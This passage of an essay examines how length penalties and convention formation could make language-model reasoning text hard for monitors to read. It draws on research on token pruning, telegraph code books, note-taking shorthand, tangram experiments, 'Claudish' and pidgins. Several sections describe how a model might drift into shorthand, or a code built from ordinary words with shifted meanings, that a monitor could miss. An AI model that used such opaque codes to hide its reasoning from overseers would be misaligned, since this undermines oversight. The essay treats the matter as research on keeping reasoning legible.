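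In one of their examples, a sentence about two people's ages shrinks to "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21", and a language model correctly restored the full solution. This is fairly easy because there are few sensible ways to get 21 from 26 and 5. A line like the one about the server has nothing comparable to limit how it can be read.

The savings were large on short problems. A model with 14 billion parameters used about 40 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. A smaller model fell from 86.2 to 78.2 percent when its reasoning was shortened to about half its usual length. When the researchers simply stopped the same model at about that length, it scored 7 percent, so which tokens are removed matters.

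Long reasoning is harder to prune. Zhao and colleagues cite later tests in which TokenSkip lost more than 20 points on long reasoning at similar compression. One reason, according to *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025), is that the method may delete words a model needs to conclude its reasoning. Newer methods seem to do better. Zhao and colleagues list ConMax, which uses reinforcement learning and removes 43 percent of tokens with a loss of 0.7 points. Another, Extra-CoT, removes more than 73 percent with no loss on one set of competition problems.

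The most useful comparison is by Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*. They tested the same levels of terseness in two ways. In one, software deleted words from the question before the model read it. In the other, the model read the full question, and the researchers told it to write its response in the terse style. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Words that remain | GPT-4o reads a stripped question | GPT-4o writes tersely | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes tersely |
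|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.8% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| No articles, prepositions, conjunctions or modal verbs | 74.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 22.1% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| Nouns and numbers | 5.8% | 88.9% | 93.0% |

So a strong model can write very tersely and still reach the answer. Weaker models can't always do this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 82.4 to 72.3 percent at the first level and to 46.9 percent at the second. The study's four multiple-choice and yes-or-no sets are weaker evidence about reasoning, because strong models often did about as well on them when they wrote only the answer.

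The stripped questions did so badly partly because the software deleted different words than a telegram sender would. It deletes words by grammatical category, and it groups "because", "if" and "unless" with prepositions, and "no" and "each" with articles. The first level of deletion removes all of these but keeps "is". The second removes "not" along with adjectives such as "more", so the loss of "not" alone can't explain the drop to 22.1 percent.

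Leaving out words also shifted effort to the reader. At the first level, GPT-5.4 read about 15 fewer tokens per question on average but wrote 18 more in response, and its cost rose by 15.4 percent.

*Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) took more care to keep words that can reverse a meaning. Deleting common function words, but never "not", "no" or "never", shortened prompts by 29.6 percent, and GPT-4o-mini's responses stayed fairly similar. However, the standard list of deletable words that Chokshi used includes "because" and "if". Heavier cutting did the most damage on commonsense questions, which have no equations to show how the parts relate.

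Another approach is to keep the links between ideas and cut other words. *Telegraph English* (2026) argues that when software deletes "therefore", the model reading the text has to guess how two claims are related, so its method replaces the word with a symbol. *Context Compression Is Not One Thing* (2026) gives the example "Honolulu @capital_of Hawaii", in which a short operator preserves the relation between the two names. This is no longer pure omission, since a reader has to learn a few symbols, but it preserves relations that omission could lose.

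### What a length penalty should do to the links

If a length penalty only makes a model leave words out, the model will drop predictable ones first, such as articles, forms of "be" and repeated subjects. A reader who has the question and the earlier steps should easily restore them. The remaining equations will often show how one step leads to the next even when the words don't.

Leaving out words that link or reverse claims is the most dangerous, but the reward gives the model more reason to keep some of these words than others. Dropping "not" or "unless" saves a token, but if the model then misreads its own text, it may lose the whole reward for a correct answer. It should therefore keep these words wherever a later step depends on them. The model has less reason to keep "because". If it can continue from the two connected facts alone, the word helps only an outside reader, and the penalty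 favors dropping it. Losing "because" should matter most in reasoning about what to do, where there are few equations and a monitor most needs to know the model's reasons.

Researchers could test this prediction by counting words such as "the" and "not" in a model's text before and after training with a penalty, and by asking readers who have the full context to restore the shortened text. The prediction would be wrong if "not" disappeared as fast as "the", or if those readers couldn't restore text that had lost only its small grammatical words.

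## Notes to oneself, shorthand and code books

In the purest kind of private code, the writer is the only intended reader, so the key never has to be shared. Someone who writes "m, bfast stf, J's thing" on a shopping list can easily read it in the shop an hour later, but nobody else could use the list.

Reasoning text is a bit like that list, since the model that writes it is also the one that has to use it.

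### When speech outruns the pen

A lecturer speaks at about 150 words a minute, and a student writes perhaps 20 to 25 by hand. The student can therefore take down roughly one word in seven, and has to shorten many of those.

Saint Michael's College's *Academic Skills*, a set of teaching notes, tells students to write phrases instead of sentences and to drop articles and forms of "be" and "have", as in a telegram. It then tells them to shorten words by keeping only the first syllable or two, or by removing the vowels, as in "bldg". If two shortened words would look the same, students add the last letter of each word, as in "prod.n" and "prod.y".

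The Open University's *Using abbreviations* gives similar advice and says that most students adopt their own set. Its examples include "R" for "research" and "soc-con" for "social construction". In another student's notes, "R" might mean "revenue" and "soc-con" might mean "social contract". The two institutions abbreviate even everyday words differently. "Management" is "mgmt" at one and "mgt" at the other, and "market" is "mkt" or "mrkt". An English speaker can guess all four because the consonants are usually enough to identify an English word, but "R" alone is not.

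The key to "R" is the student's memory of the course. As that memory fades, the student gradually becomes a stranger to the notes.

Textbooks explain much of what a reader needs to decode shorthand. In Isaac Pitman's system, published in 1837, a light stroke is "p" and the same stroke made heavier is "b". John Robert Gregg's 1888 system distinguishes such pairs by stroke length instead. But fast writers of Pitman leave out most vowels, so "pat" and "pot" can look identical, and experienced writers of any system add their own short forms. Charles Dickens learned shorthand from a manual as a young man and altered it so much that scholars are still deciphering some of his notes.

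### One word for a whole phrase

Telegraph customers saved money by replacing whole phrases with single code words, which shortened messages more than leaving out words like "the". Bellovin's *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* describes the code books that businesses and travelers used for this. In 1866, a twenty-word transatlantic telegram cost $100. In a travelers' code of 1896, "GURBION" meant that customs officers had seized the sender's trunk, and a later business code used "ENBET" for "Captain is insane".

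Many code words were ordinary English words. "GULLIBLE" meant that customs had seized baggage. A mining stockbroker's code used "REVERE" to tell a client that the wires had been down, that the order had arrived too late for that day's trading, and that the firm would try again tomorrow. Someone without the book could not have worked out that message from the word.

Telegraph companies charged by the word, so the compilers of these books tried to reduce the number of words in a message. "Delivered in time to San Francisco" took two five-letter code words, and compilers asked whether a customer could run them together as "MAGFDYHFJU" and pay for one. In 1903, international rules limited a word to ten letters and required that it be pronounceable in one of eight languages. Compilers responded with codes built from pronounceable syllables. In 1929, new rules required only a certain share of vowels,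 and compilers changed their codes again.

Such codes had little redundancy to help catch mistakes. A wool dealer named Primrose telegraphed his agent in a mixture of private code and plain English, in which "BAY" meant "I have bought". A single extra dot in the Morse code turned it into "BUY". The agent read this as an instruction to buy, and the rest of the message gave the quantity as 500,000 pounds of wool. Primrose lost $20,000 and sued the telegraph company, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1894. Careful compilers tried to prevent such mix-ups by never using common business words such as "purchase" as code words.

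People also made the opposite mistake and took plain English for code. Staff at a New York brokerage tried one code book after another on an unsigned message about a leopard, seventy monkeys and something called Otho. The message meant that an employee's son was arriving from Africa on the steamship Otho and needed an import permit for his animals.

Anyone who monitors reasoning text could make either mistake, because a model can mix ordinary words with coded ones and does not mark which are which.

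### Where the key is

The three human cases differ mainly in where the key is kept:

| Case | What the writer saves | Where the key is | What a stranger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal notes | Time with the pen | The writer's memory | The writer, or a good knowledge of the subject |
| Shorthand | Time with the pen | A textbook, plus personal habits | Lessons and samples of the writer's hand |
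| Code book | Money per word | The book | The book |

A model's memory works differently from a student's. While working on a question, the model can consult everything it has written so far, so an abbreviation it defines at the start is still usable thousands of tokens later. An outsider who reads from the beginning can also use the definition, but a monitor that sees only an excerpt may miss it.

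Those notes are normally gone when the next question arrives. If the model then uses an abbreviation without defining it, the meaning must be stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model may have learned the abbreviation from human writing during pretraining, in which case many people know it too. Or the abbreviation may have developed during reinforcement learning. In that case there would be no written code book, and a reader could work out the meaning only by comparing many uses.

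### The shorthand of DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025, with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. When the model works on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it begins in fairly complete sentences. Later in the same text, it uses fewer forms of "be", shortens its sentences and leaves out the spaces in lists such as "1,2,3,4". It also makes a list of short names for the animals.

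This looks like a model inventing a compact language to avoid the penalty. But the short names don't save any tokens:

| Word | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

The short names don't save tokens later either, at least in one passage, which takes 92 tokens with the short names and 89 with the full names.

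"Dg" saves effort when people write by hand, and it follows the vowel-dropping rule that both sets of student advice recommend. The model seems to have picked up this habit even though it saves nothing in the model's own text.

Its occasional Chinese words suggest the same. Most fit their context, such as the word for "at least", and a bilingual student might well jot them down. Saint Michael's College tells students not to take notes in their native language but allows the occasional word. Sometimes the Chinese in a model's reasoning text contains typing errors. In one case, the phrase for "also don't know" ends in 到 instead of 道. Both characters are pronounced "dào", and people who type Chinese by sound can easily select the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from text that people typed. The error doesn't shorten the phrase, which has four characters either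 way.

This is strong evidence of where the forms came from, but weaker evidence of why the model uses them so much. Dropping "is" does save tokens, so the penalty may have favored the whole style of hurried notes, and "Dg" may have become common as part of that style.

### Does imitation make the text safe to read?

Dickens's notes give reason to doubt that people could read a model's reasoning text, even if the model only imitated human shorthand. A model could write the way people write to themselves, using no new words, and a monitor might still have to guess what it meant.

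The token counts also don't rule out that training created the habit. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the three wasted tokens in that passage reduce the reward by only 0.0003, while a correct answer earns 1. Two attempts at the same question can easily differ by hundreds of tokens for other reasons, so the penalty gives training almost no signal to remove "Dg". Training also reinforces any habit that happens to appear in successful attempts, so it could produce a shorthand that is both new and inefficient.

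People who work on hard problems often invent notation, as the inventors of calculus did, but they don't invent whole languages for the purpose. Lojban, which was designed to be less ambiguous than natural languages, has not featured in important discoveries. This is a more general argument against expecting models to invent languages, but the comparison may not hold. A person has to learn a new language as a separate, laborious task, whereas training continually adjusts how a model uses all its tokens. A model could therefore develop a private language through many small changes rather than deliberate invention. Even new notation alone would be opaque to readers who hadn't learned it.

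If separate training runs all imitate the same human notes, the resulting models should be able to follow each other's text easily. Sullivan and Koller trained each of three small models five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, on the same school word problems. They then gave each trained version partial reasoning from other versions of the same model trained the same way, without the question, and had it predict the answer. For two of the three models, the versions trained with reinforcement learning predicted answers from each other's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned versions did. For the third, which could already solve many of the problems before training, the reinforcement learning versions did better.

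So imitation of a common source can't fully explain those two models. Still, the fine-tuned siblings had all copied the same worked solutions, which gave them an advantage. The experiment shows that separate runs can diverge, but because the reward depended only on correct answers, it doesn't show that any run developed a code to save tokens.

### Text that models read better than people

Models can produce a compact code when asked. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models to compress documents for another language model and disregard human readers. The models were allowed to mix languages and replace words with symbols and emoji. In the main result, text cut to 27.9 percent of its original length kept 99.5 percent of its meaning, measured mainly by how well models could answer questions from it.

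University students answered questions about ten long passages less accurately when they had only the compressed versions, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written those versions, remained highly accurate. The compressed text was also very unlike ordinary prose. Measured with one small model, it carried about 7.5 bits of information per token, compared with about 3.3 for the originals and about 3.5 for ordinary summaries.

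Much of the code nevertheless comes from human shorthand. In a court judgment about the sale of an apartment, for example, the buyer becomes "π", the developer "Δ1" and the contract "K". American law students have long used π, Δ and K in their notes to mean plaintiff, defendant and contract. The apartment becomes a picture of a house, defined by the address next to it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the code was private to the model that wrote it. Six models compressed passages, and each then answered 214 questions using every model's versions:

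| Model that compressed the text | Its own accuracy | Best other reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.4% | Gemini, 93.0% |
| GPT | 92.5% | Claude, 94.4% |
| Gemini | 88.3% | Claude, 84.1% |
| DeepSeek | 78.5% | Gemini, 88.3% |
| Qwen | 74.3% | Gemini, 85.5% |
| Kimi | 68.7% | Gemini, 77.1% |

With the full passages, all six scored between 93 and 97 percent. In four of the six cases, another model read the compressed text better than its writer did, which would be surprising if the text were a private shorthand. Kimi was the worst of the six at reading its own text. Where accuracy fell, the main problem was probably that the writer had dropped details or expressed them badly, not that readers lacked a key.

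However, the instructions required text that any language model could understand without a code book, so the models had no reason to invent anything private. None of them learned the code through a reward, either. The experiment shows that text can be hard for people to understand and easy for models, but not that training will produce such text.

The results also give some idea of how much a model gains by writing opaque text. DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 tokens when answering from the full passages, 628 when answering from Claude's compressed versions and 2,493 when answering from Kimi's. If a model were writing for itself, the extra tokens would count toward its own length penalty. In a separate test of memory for long conversations, compressed text used 1,382 tokens per question and gave 62.5 percent accuracy, while ordinary summaries used 1,366 and gave 61.1 percent. Readable English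 was therefore almost as accurate at about the same length. At stronger compression, the opaque text had a larger advantage over summaries.

A monitor could have a model expand terse reasoning into plain English. *SemanticZip* (2026) uses models to turn dense cues back into full instructions or summaries. The expanded text only has to serve the same task, so its wording may differ from the original. This is risky for a monitor because the expanding model may read a strange step as an ordinary one, as human readers do.

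### What further training should show

If models imitate human shorthand, their abbreviations should save letters whether or not they save tokens. They should look like student notes, with missing vowels and familiar symbols, and models should keep using "Dg" after further training. If training under a length penalty leads models to invent a code, the abbreviations should save tokens.

An efficient code invented by a model might consist of ordinary English words with shifted meanings, and probably wouldn't look like "Dg". A model's shortest signs are common words, which are already single tokens, so it would do better to let a word such as "rain" stand for a long file name or for a condition that it would otherwise have to spell out each time. "GULLIBLE" and "REVERE" worked this way. A monitor could overlook such a code far more easily than a page of missing vowels.

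Compilers of telegraph codes revised them whenever the rules for how messages were charged changed, which suggests a way to tell invented code from imitated shorthand. Researchers could train copies of one model with a penalty per token in some runs and a penalty per letter in others. An invented code should differ between the two, because "Dg" reduces the penalty only when letters are counted, whereas imitated shorthand should stay much the same. The problems would have to be long and repeat the same names often. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, using a two-token abbreviation for a one-token name 300 times lowers the reward by 0.03, which is more likely to affect training than the 0.0003 lost by using it three times. If "Dg" persisted under the per-token penalty even in these long problems, that would be strong evidence of imitation.

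## Jargon: how insiders shorten what they say often

Two people who keep talking about the same things develop a shorthand, which they understand because they both remember the conversation. Psychologists have observed this in the laboratory, where it takes less than half an hour.

### From 41 words to 8

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied eight pairs of students, with a screen between the two students in each pair. Each student had the same 12 tangrams, black figures that look vaguely like people, animals or objects but have no names. One student, the director, had them in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, had to put their own set into the same order by listening and asking questions. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

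Here is how one director referred to one of the figures:

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, so the total for the whole set fell from about 490 words to about 100. The pairs still made mistakes on only 2 percent of placements.

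A pair reaches a short name in steps. The director proposes a description, and the matcher accepts it, usually with "okay", asks for more, or proposes a different one. In one exchange, the director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed and used the matcher's version in the next round. Once both know that a description has worked, the director can drop a detail and see whether the matcher still finds the figure. If so, the pair starts from the shorter version next time. The director's first description and an "okay" were enough for 18 percent of placements in the first round and 84 percent by the sixth.

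Speakers often drop the details a stranger would need. In the first round, directors described 42 percent of the figures by both what they resembled and their geometry, such as a diamond on top of a column. In the last round, 77 percent of references used only the resemblance. A few relied only on the pair's shared history, such as "the one we got confused on last time", which an outsider would not understand.

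Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners minimize their joint effort, which includes the matcher's questions as well as the director's words. A simpler theory is that speakers look for the shortest phrase that picks out the figure. That theory predicts that descriptions will get shorter toward the end of each round, when there are fewer other figures to rule out. In the first round they shortened by 4.6 words per position, but in the sixth by only 0.4, because by then the pair had names that worked whichever figures remained.

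### Drawings that turn into symbols

Repetition seems to shorten descriptions much less when there is no listener. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier experiment in which people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less than people who spoke to a listener.

*Foundations of representation* (Garrod and colleagues, 2007) found something similar with pictures. Participants in a game like Pictionary repeatedly drew the same concepts for a partner to identify. Their drawings began as recognizable pictures and ended as simple marks that no longer resembled the concepts. This happened when partners could interact and give feedback, but not through repetition alone. The marks themselves carried less information, and partners relied on their memory of earlier use to interpret them. A later paper by Garrod, *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*,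 compared this with a version in which participants passed drawings along without interacting. Those drawings did not become systematically simpler or more symbolic.

A model writing reasoning text has no matcher to say "okay", but it does read its own text, and reinforcement learning rewards it when that text leads to a right answer. This feedback is much slower, since it works across thousands of training problems, while a matcher responds within seconds. Experiments have to settle whether it can produce conventions.

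### How much an outsider misses

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had people listen in on conversations of this kind and try to arrange the figures themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, summarize the results:

| Listener | Figures placed correctly |
|---|---|
| The director's partner | Nearly all |
| Overhearer from round 1 | About 80%, rising to about 90% by round 4 |
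| Overhearer from round 3 | 68–73% |

The overhearers in the middle row heard every word that the partner heard. They did worse because they couldn't ask questions, and because the conversation moved on once the partner understood, even if the overhearers hadn't. The latecomers, who also missed the first two rounds, did worst, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

Shared history replaces explicit content. The partners can say just "the ice skater" because they remember the two arms, while someone who doesn't would need a longer description. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe this common ground as continually growing, since each reference the partners accept adds to it. An outsider therefore falls further behind as the conversation goes on.

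Outsiders can still often understand insiders' descriptions, though. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues gave outsiders single exchanges from other people's tangram games, out of context, and asked them to pick the figure being described from all 12. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. Descriptions from the last round were only slightly harder to match to a figure than those from the first, and in one of the two experiments the difference could have been due to chance.

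The length of a description also had little effect on how well outsiders did. They did worse when the description was unlike what other groups said. A short name such as "the ice skater" is easy to understand if most people see a skater in the figure, but if a pair describes something few others would see, a longer description doesn't help much. This suggests that brevity makes text hard to understand mainly when the short form is also idiosyncratic.

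These outsiders had the advantage of choosing among 12 pictures in front of them and learning after each choice whether it was right. Someone who meets an unexplained term in a model's reasoning usually has no list of possible meanings and nobody to confirm a guess.

A model that reads another model's reasoning may also be a poor overhearer. Wang and colleagues gave seven models the transcripts of conversations in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets. The students were 100 percent accurate and used about half as many words by the second round. The highest accuracy any model reached in any round was 76.5 percent, by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no model improved consistently as it read more rounds from the same pair. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of their errors came from handling the images. But the results suggest that a monitor may not learn a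 model's private terms simply by reading more of its text.

### When a whole field does it

The same process happens over generations in a technical field and within a few pages in a single paper. The linguist M. A. K. Halliday traced the wording of one popular article about glass. It begins with how glass cracks, goes on to "the rate at which cracks grow" and "the rate of crack growth", and ends up with "crack growth rate". These steps turn a statement into a noun, which linguists call nominalization, so the next sentence can say something about the whole idea. A reader who starts at the beginning has no trouble with the final phrase, but someone who starts near the end has to work out how its three nouns are related.

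Stefania Degaetano-Ortlieb and Elke Teich studied papers that the Royal Society of London published between 1665 and 1869. They found that as the sciences specialized, their vocabulary grew while their grammar settled into fewer and denser patterns. They interpret this as a move toward an efficient code for experts writing to each other.

Such noun compounds leave out the words that show how their parts are related. Three nouns in a row can be grouped in two ways, four in five ways and five in 14. "Glass crack growth rate" has four nouns, so it has five possible groupings. An expert doesn't notice the alternatives because people in the field have already settled on one, but a newcomer has to work out the right grouping from knowledge of the subject. A classic example of a misleading compound is the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which can be read to mean that the squad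 helped a dog bite someone.

Some jargon names a concept for which ordinary English has no short expression. "Standard deviation", for example, replaces a sentence of explanation each time it is used. Other jargon mainly shows that the writer belongs to a group. Slang such as "rizz", which Boyce and colleagues mention, replaces "charm" and saves no words. One test is to replace the term with plain wording. If the text gets much longer or less exact, the term was useful. If the plain wording is just as exact and no longer, the term probably came from habit or a wish to sound like an insider. "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" fails this test, because "Only owners can merge" is shorter.

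In a 2022 study, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson attributed the difficulty of legal language to poor writing rather than specialized concepts.

Reinforcement learning on answers doesn't reward a model for signaling that it belongs to a group, so it should favor terms that save tokens or help the model keep track of a problem. If jargon that signals group membership appears in reasoning text anyway, it most likely comes from the human writing the model learned from.

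### Is AI prose really harder to read?

Many people have complained that recent models write in a dense, odd style. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested this by counting features that earlier research had linked to slow or mistaken reading:

| Feature | Example from a model | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "verified red" | The reader expects other words |
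| Long dependencies | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | The reader must remember "cat" until "is" |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |
| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out the grouping |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader must reclassify the word |
| Things that act like people | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The reader expects a living subject |

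The study covered nine recent models: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each held ten casual conversations with a simulated user, fixed bugs in five software projects and wrote 70 school essays. Five smaller models, most of them older in style, did some of the same tasks for comparison.

A writer may use rare word sequences because the subject is unusual. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but uses more ordinary words. If stacked nouns become rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content with fewer of them.

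In all three settings, text from nearly all nine models contained more sequences of rare words than the retranslated versions did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, things described as acting like people, and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were more common in the retranslated versions, so the models seem to prefer leaving the optional word out. Stacked nouns and long dependencies also became less common after retranslation in chat and coding, but mostly not in the essays.

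Translation programs favor common wording, so some of this would happen to any text. The smaller models provide a rough check. Text from the Llama models and the basic version of Olmo changed little, but text from the version of Olmo trained to reason changed about as much as text from the nine recent models. The effect grew from the basic Olmo model to the instruction-trained one, and again to the reasoning model. We would expect this if later training causes the style, although the three versions differ in more than one way.

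The comparison with human writing supports the same conclusion. All nine models used more rare word sequences than good student essays did, and more often described things as if they were people. In conversation, most models' text also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the human text. But the human conversation text came from film and television subtitles, which rarely cover topics such as how to choose a money market fund, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter.

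Newer models sometimes score better than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

Clark and colleagues counted features and did not test readers, so their study does not show how much comprehension suffers. They also analyzed only a model's replies to its user, leaving out its reasoning text and whatever it wrote between actions while coding. The study therefore does not show whether reasoning text is denser or plainer than replies, and either is possible. Developers train replies to please readers, which should make them clearer than reasoning text. But a reply fits hours of work into a few lines, while reasoning text has room to spell things out.

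A user who reads such a reply is much like someone who starts overhearing a conversation partway through. In the coding sessions, the model had read the files, run the tests and seen the errors, while the simulated user saw only the messages. The model could therefore use a name it had coined along the way without the user having seen the context that explained it. Clark and colleagues also found smaller effects in the single essays than in the long exchanges, and suggest that long exchanges call for more compression.

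### A length penalty and the word "that"

The same paper tests whether a length penalty can cause part of this style. Clark and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, structured descriptions of events to turn into sentences. The reward was 1 for a correct, well-formed sentence, minus a penalty for each token. Many sentences had two correct versions, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote", which is one token shorter.

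In half of the runs there was also an anchor, a deduction for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Their theory gives the best trade-off between the two as

new odds of the short form = old odds × e^(length penalty × tokens saved ÷ anchor strength)

With an anchor strength of 0.04, as in the experiment, a model that originally used each version half the time should end up here:

| Penalty per token | Short form, when it saves one token |
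|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

Without an anchor, nothing in the reward counteracts the penalty, so even a tiny penalty should eventually make the model choose the short form every time. The results matched this prediction. With the anchor, the short form became gradually more common as the penalty rose. Without it, the model omitted "that" in over 98 percent of cases at every penalty tested, for both of the trained constructions where "that" is optional.

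Levy and Jaeger found that speakers keep the word "that" when what follows is hard to predict, which helps the listener. But the trained model dropped the word whether or not a reader would have needed it, because only a program checked its sentences, and the program accepted either version.

The habit also spread to similar constructions the model had not practiced, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but much less to unrelated ones. Of four other choices, only the one between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the anchor.

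Without a penalty or an anchor, the preference for the short form ended up anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random starting conditions. So a model's wording can change a lot when the reward favors neither form.

This is good evidence that a length penalty causes omission, but it doesn't explain the rest of the style. The model in the experiment did not have the option of using stacked nouns, nouns as verbs or personification, and some of these save no tokens. The sentences were short, but the penalties were large, at least 100 times the 0.0001 in the earlier examples. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, long reasoning text would lose the entire reward for a correct answer after 100 tokens.

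### Claudish

The style is nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for it, describes it in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* as compact technical vocabulary packed into very short statements about complicated relationships. Typical expressions are "gated on", for something that can't go ahead until a condition is met, and "load-bearing", for a part that others depend on.

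Clark and colleagues reproduce two sentences from Claude models that show what a reader has to decode:

| Claude's words | In plain English | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I ran each of these tests on the old code and confirmed that it failed. | Programmers call a failing test "red", and a new test should fail on code that still has the bug |
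| "an existing check that covered str but forgot its sibling scalar-like type bytes" | The check handled text but not raw data, which is a similar type. | "Str" and "bytes" are Python's names for text and raw data |

The plain version of the first sentence is longer, and the Claude version is precise for anyone who knows the convention. The plain version of the second sentence is slightly shorter and loses the exact names of the types, but most of what it removes is decoration, such as the metaphor of a check forgetting a sibling.

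Deng points out that most of these words already existed in some technical field. Claudish differs from the jargon of one profession because Claude can draw on the terminology of many fields at once, which no individual could do. An engineer may know "load-bearing" and a programmer "byte-identical", which describes two files that match exactly, but a reader of Claudish needs both vocabularies. A dictionary helps because the terms have public meanings. In this respect Claudish is closer to ordinary jargon than to a private code, even if some people suspect that Claude learned to write for other models.

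People can become insiders too. Deng says he now catches himself describing things as "gated" or "byte-identical", and he has noticed others in the technology industry doing the same. They have slowly learned the style as overhearers, which makes it easier for them but no clearer to everyone else.

### Teaching models to form conventions

Claudish consists mostly of terms a model already has when a conversation begins. Coining a new short name during a conversation is a separate skill, and models had little of it until researchers trained them for it.

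In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) had models describe four everyday items over six rounds without using the items' names. People shortened their messages to an average of 17 characters by the last round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not get more concise. They often wrote longer messages as the game went on and added new words for the same item. Asking them to be efficient didn't work well.

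The researchers then trained the two open models on dialogue from television scripts, where characters use a long description once and a short one afterward. One model's messages now shrank by 26 percent over the game, and the other's by 14 percent. Like people, the models mostly dropped phrases from their earlier wording. They also sometimes condensed it, changing "the mattress that is filled with liquid" to "the liquid-filled mattress", for example.

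That training used human examples of shortening. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, showed that a model can acquire the skill without them. Their speaker model wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model used each one to guess which of four pictures it meant. Training then favored the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed. They also trained versions that looked only at success or only at length:

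| What training favored | Messages over the game | Listener's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success and brevity | 41% shorter | Rises |
| Success only | 7% longer | High |
| Brevity only | Short | Near chance |

The first two results come from games in which people tried to identify photographs, and the third comes from games with a model as the listener. Kanwal and colleagues found much the same when people named alien objects, in that useful short names developed only under both pressures. The model trained for both mostly dropped small grammatical words and kept nouns, verbs and adjectives, as people do in telegrams.

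The conventions were also easy to use. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people responded 52 percent faster than at the start. So a reward for brevity can produce language that suits human readers, at least when the history is short and the reader has seen all of it. Everyone in these games took part from the first round and learned the right answer after every guess.

In both the television scripts and the picture games, descriptions worked better when they suited someone else. A model that writes reasoning text under a length penalty is writing for itself, so it can shorten a name as soon as it can understand the shorter form.

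### Which terms should appear in reasoning text

A model should coin short names only for things it mentions more than once in a task. Suppose it is looking for a software fault and keeps returning to "the test that fails only when the server restarts during an upload". If every word is one token, this phrase takes 12 tokens, while "the restart test" takes three. Using the short name 20 times saves 180 tokens, or 0.018 of reward at a penalty of 0.0001 per token. This gain is small but grows with the length of the task, so long coding jobs should produce more such names than school math problems.

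Defining the name also has little benefit if the long description is still in the model's context, and a remark such as "(call this the restart test)" adds about seven tokens. The director in the tangram game never announced that "the ice skater" would be the figure's name, since the term followed from what the pair had already said.

Readers who saw the first use of such terms should therefore understand them best, and readers who start partway through should do worse, like the overhearers who joined in round three. Terms that carry over from one training problem to another would be even harder to understand, because no reader could look up their first use.

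To test this, researchers could have one group read a long reasoning text from the beginning and another read only its last third, then ask both groups what its recurring terms refer to. If the two groups did equally well, or if the terms mostly named things that came up once, shared history would be the wrong explanation.

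## Pidgins, closed communities and new learners

Jargon grows among people who already understand each other. People who share no language but have to trade or work together instead develop a pidgin, with few words, regular grammar and long phrases that a newcomer can work out from the individual words.

### What strangers build together

A pidgin is a simplified language that develops between groups with no common language, for limited purposes such as trade or plantation work. It is nobody's first language. If children grow up speaking it and people come to use it for everything, linguists call it a creole, although they disagree about whether all creoles began as pidgins.

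Russian and Norwegian traders met in the Arctic every summer for more than a century and spoke a pidgin called Russenorsk. Linguists know only a few hundred of its words. A single preposition, "på", covered most of what English speakers express with "in", "on", "to", "at" and "of".

Tok Pisin, now an official language of Papua New Guinea, took most of its vocabulary from English. Its speakers made a small stock of words go further by combining them:

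| Tok Pisin | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| gras bilong het | grass belonging to head | hair |
| gras bilong maus | grass belonging to mouth | moustache |
| haus sik | house sick | hospital |
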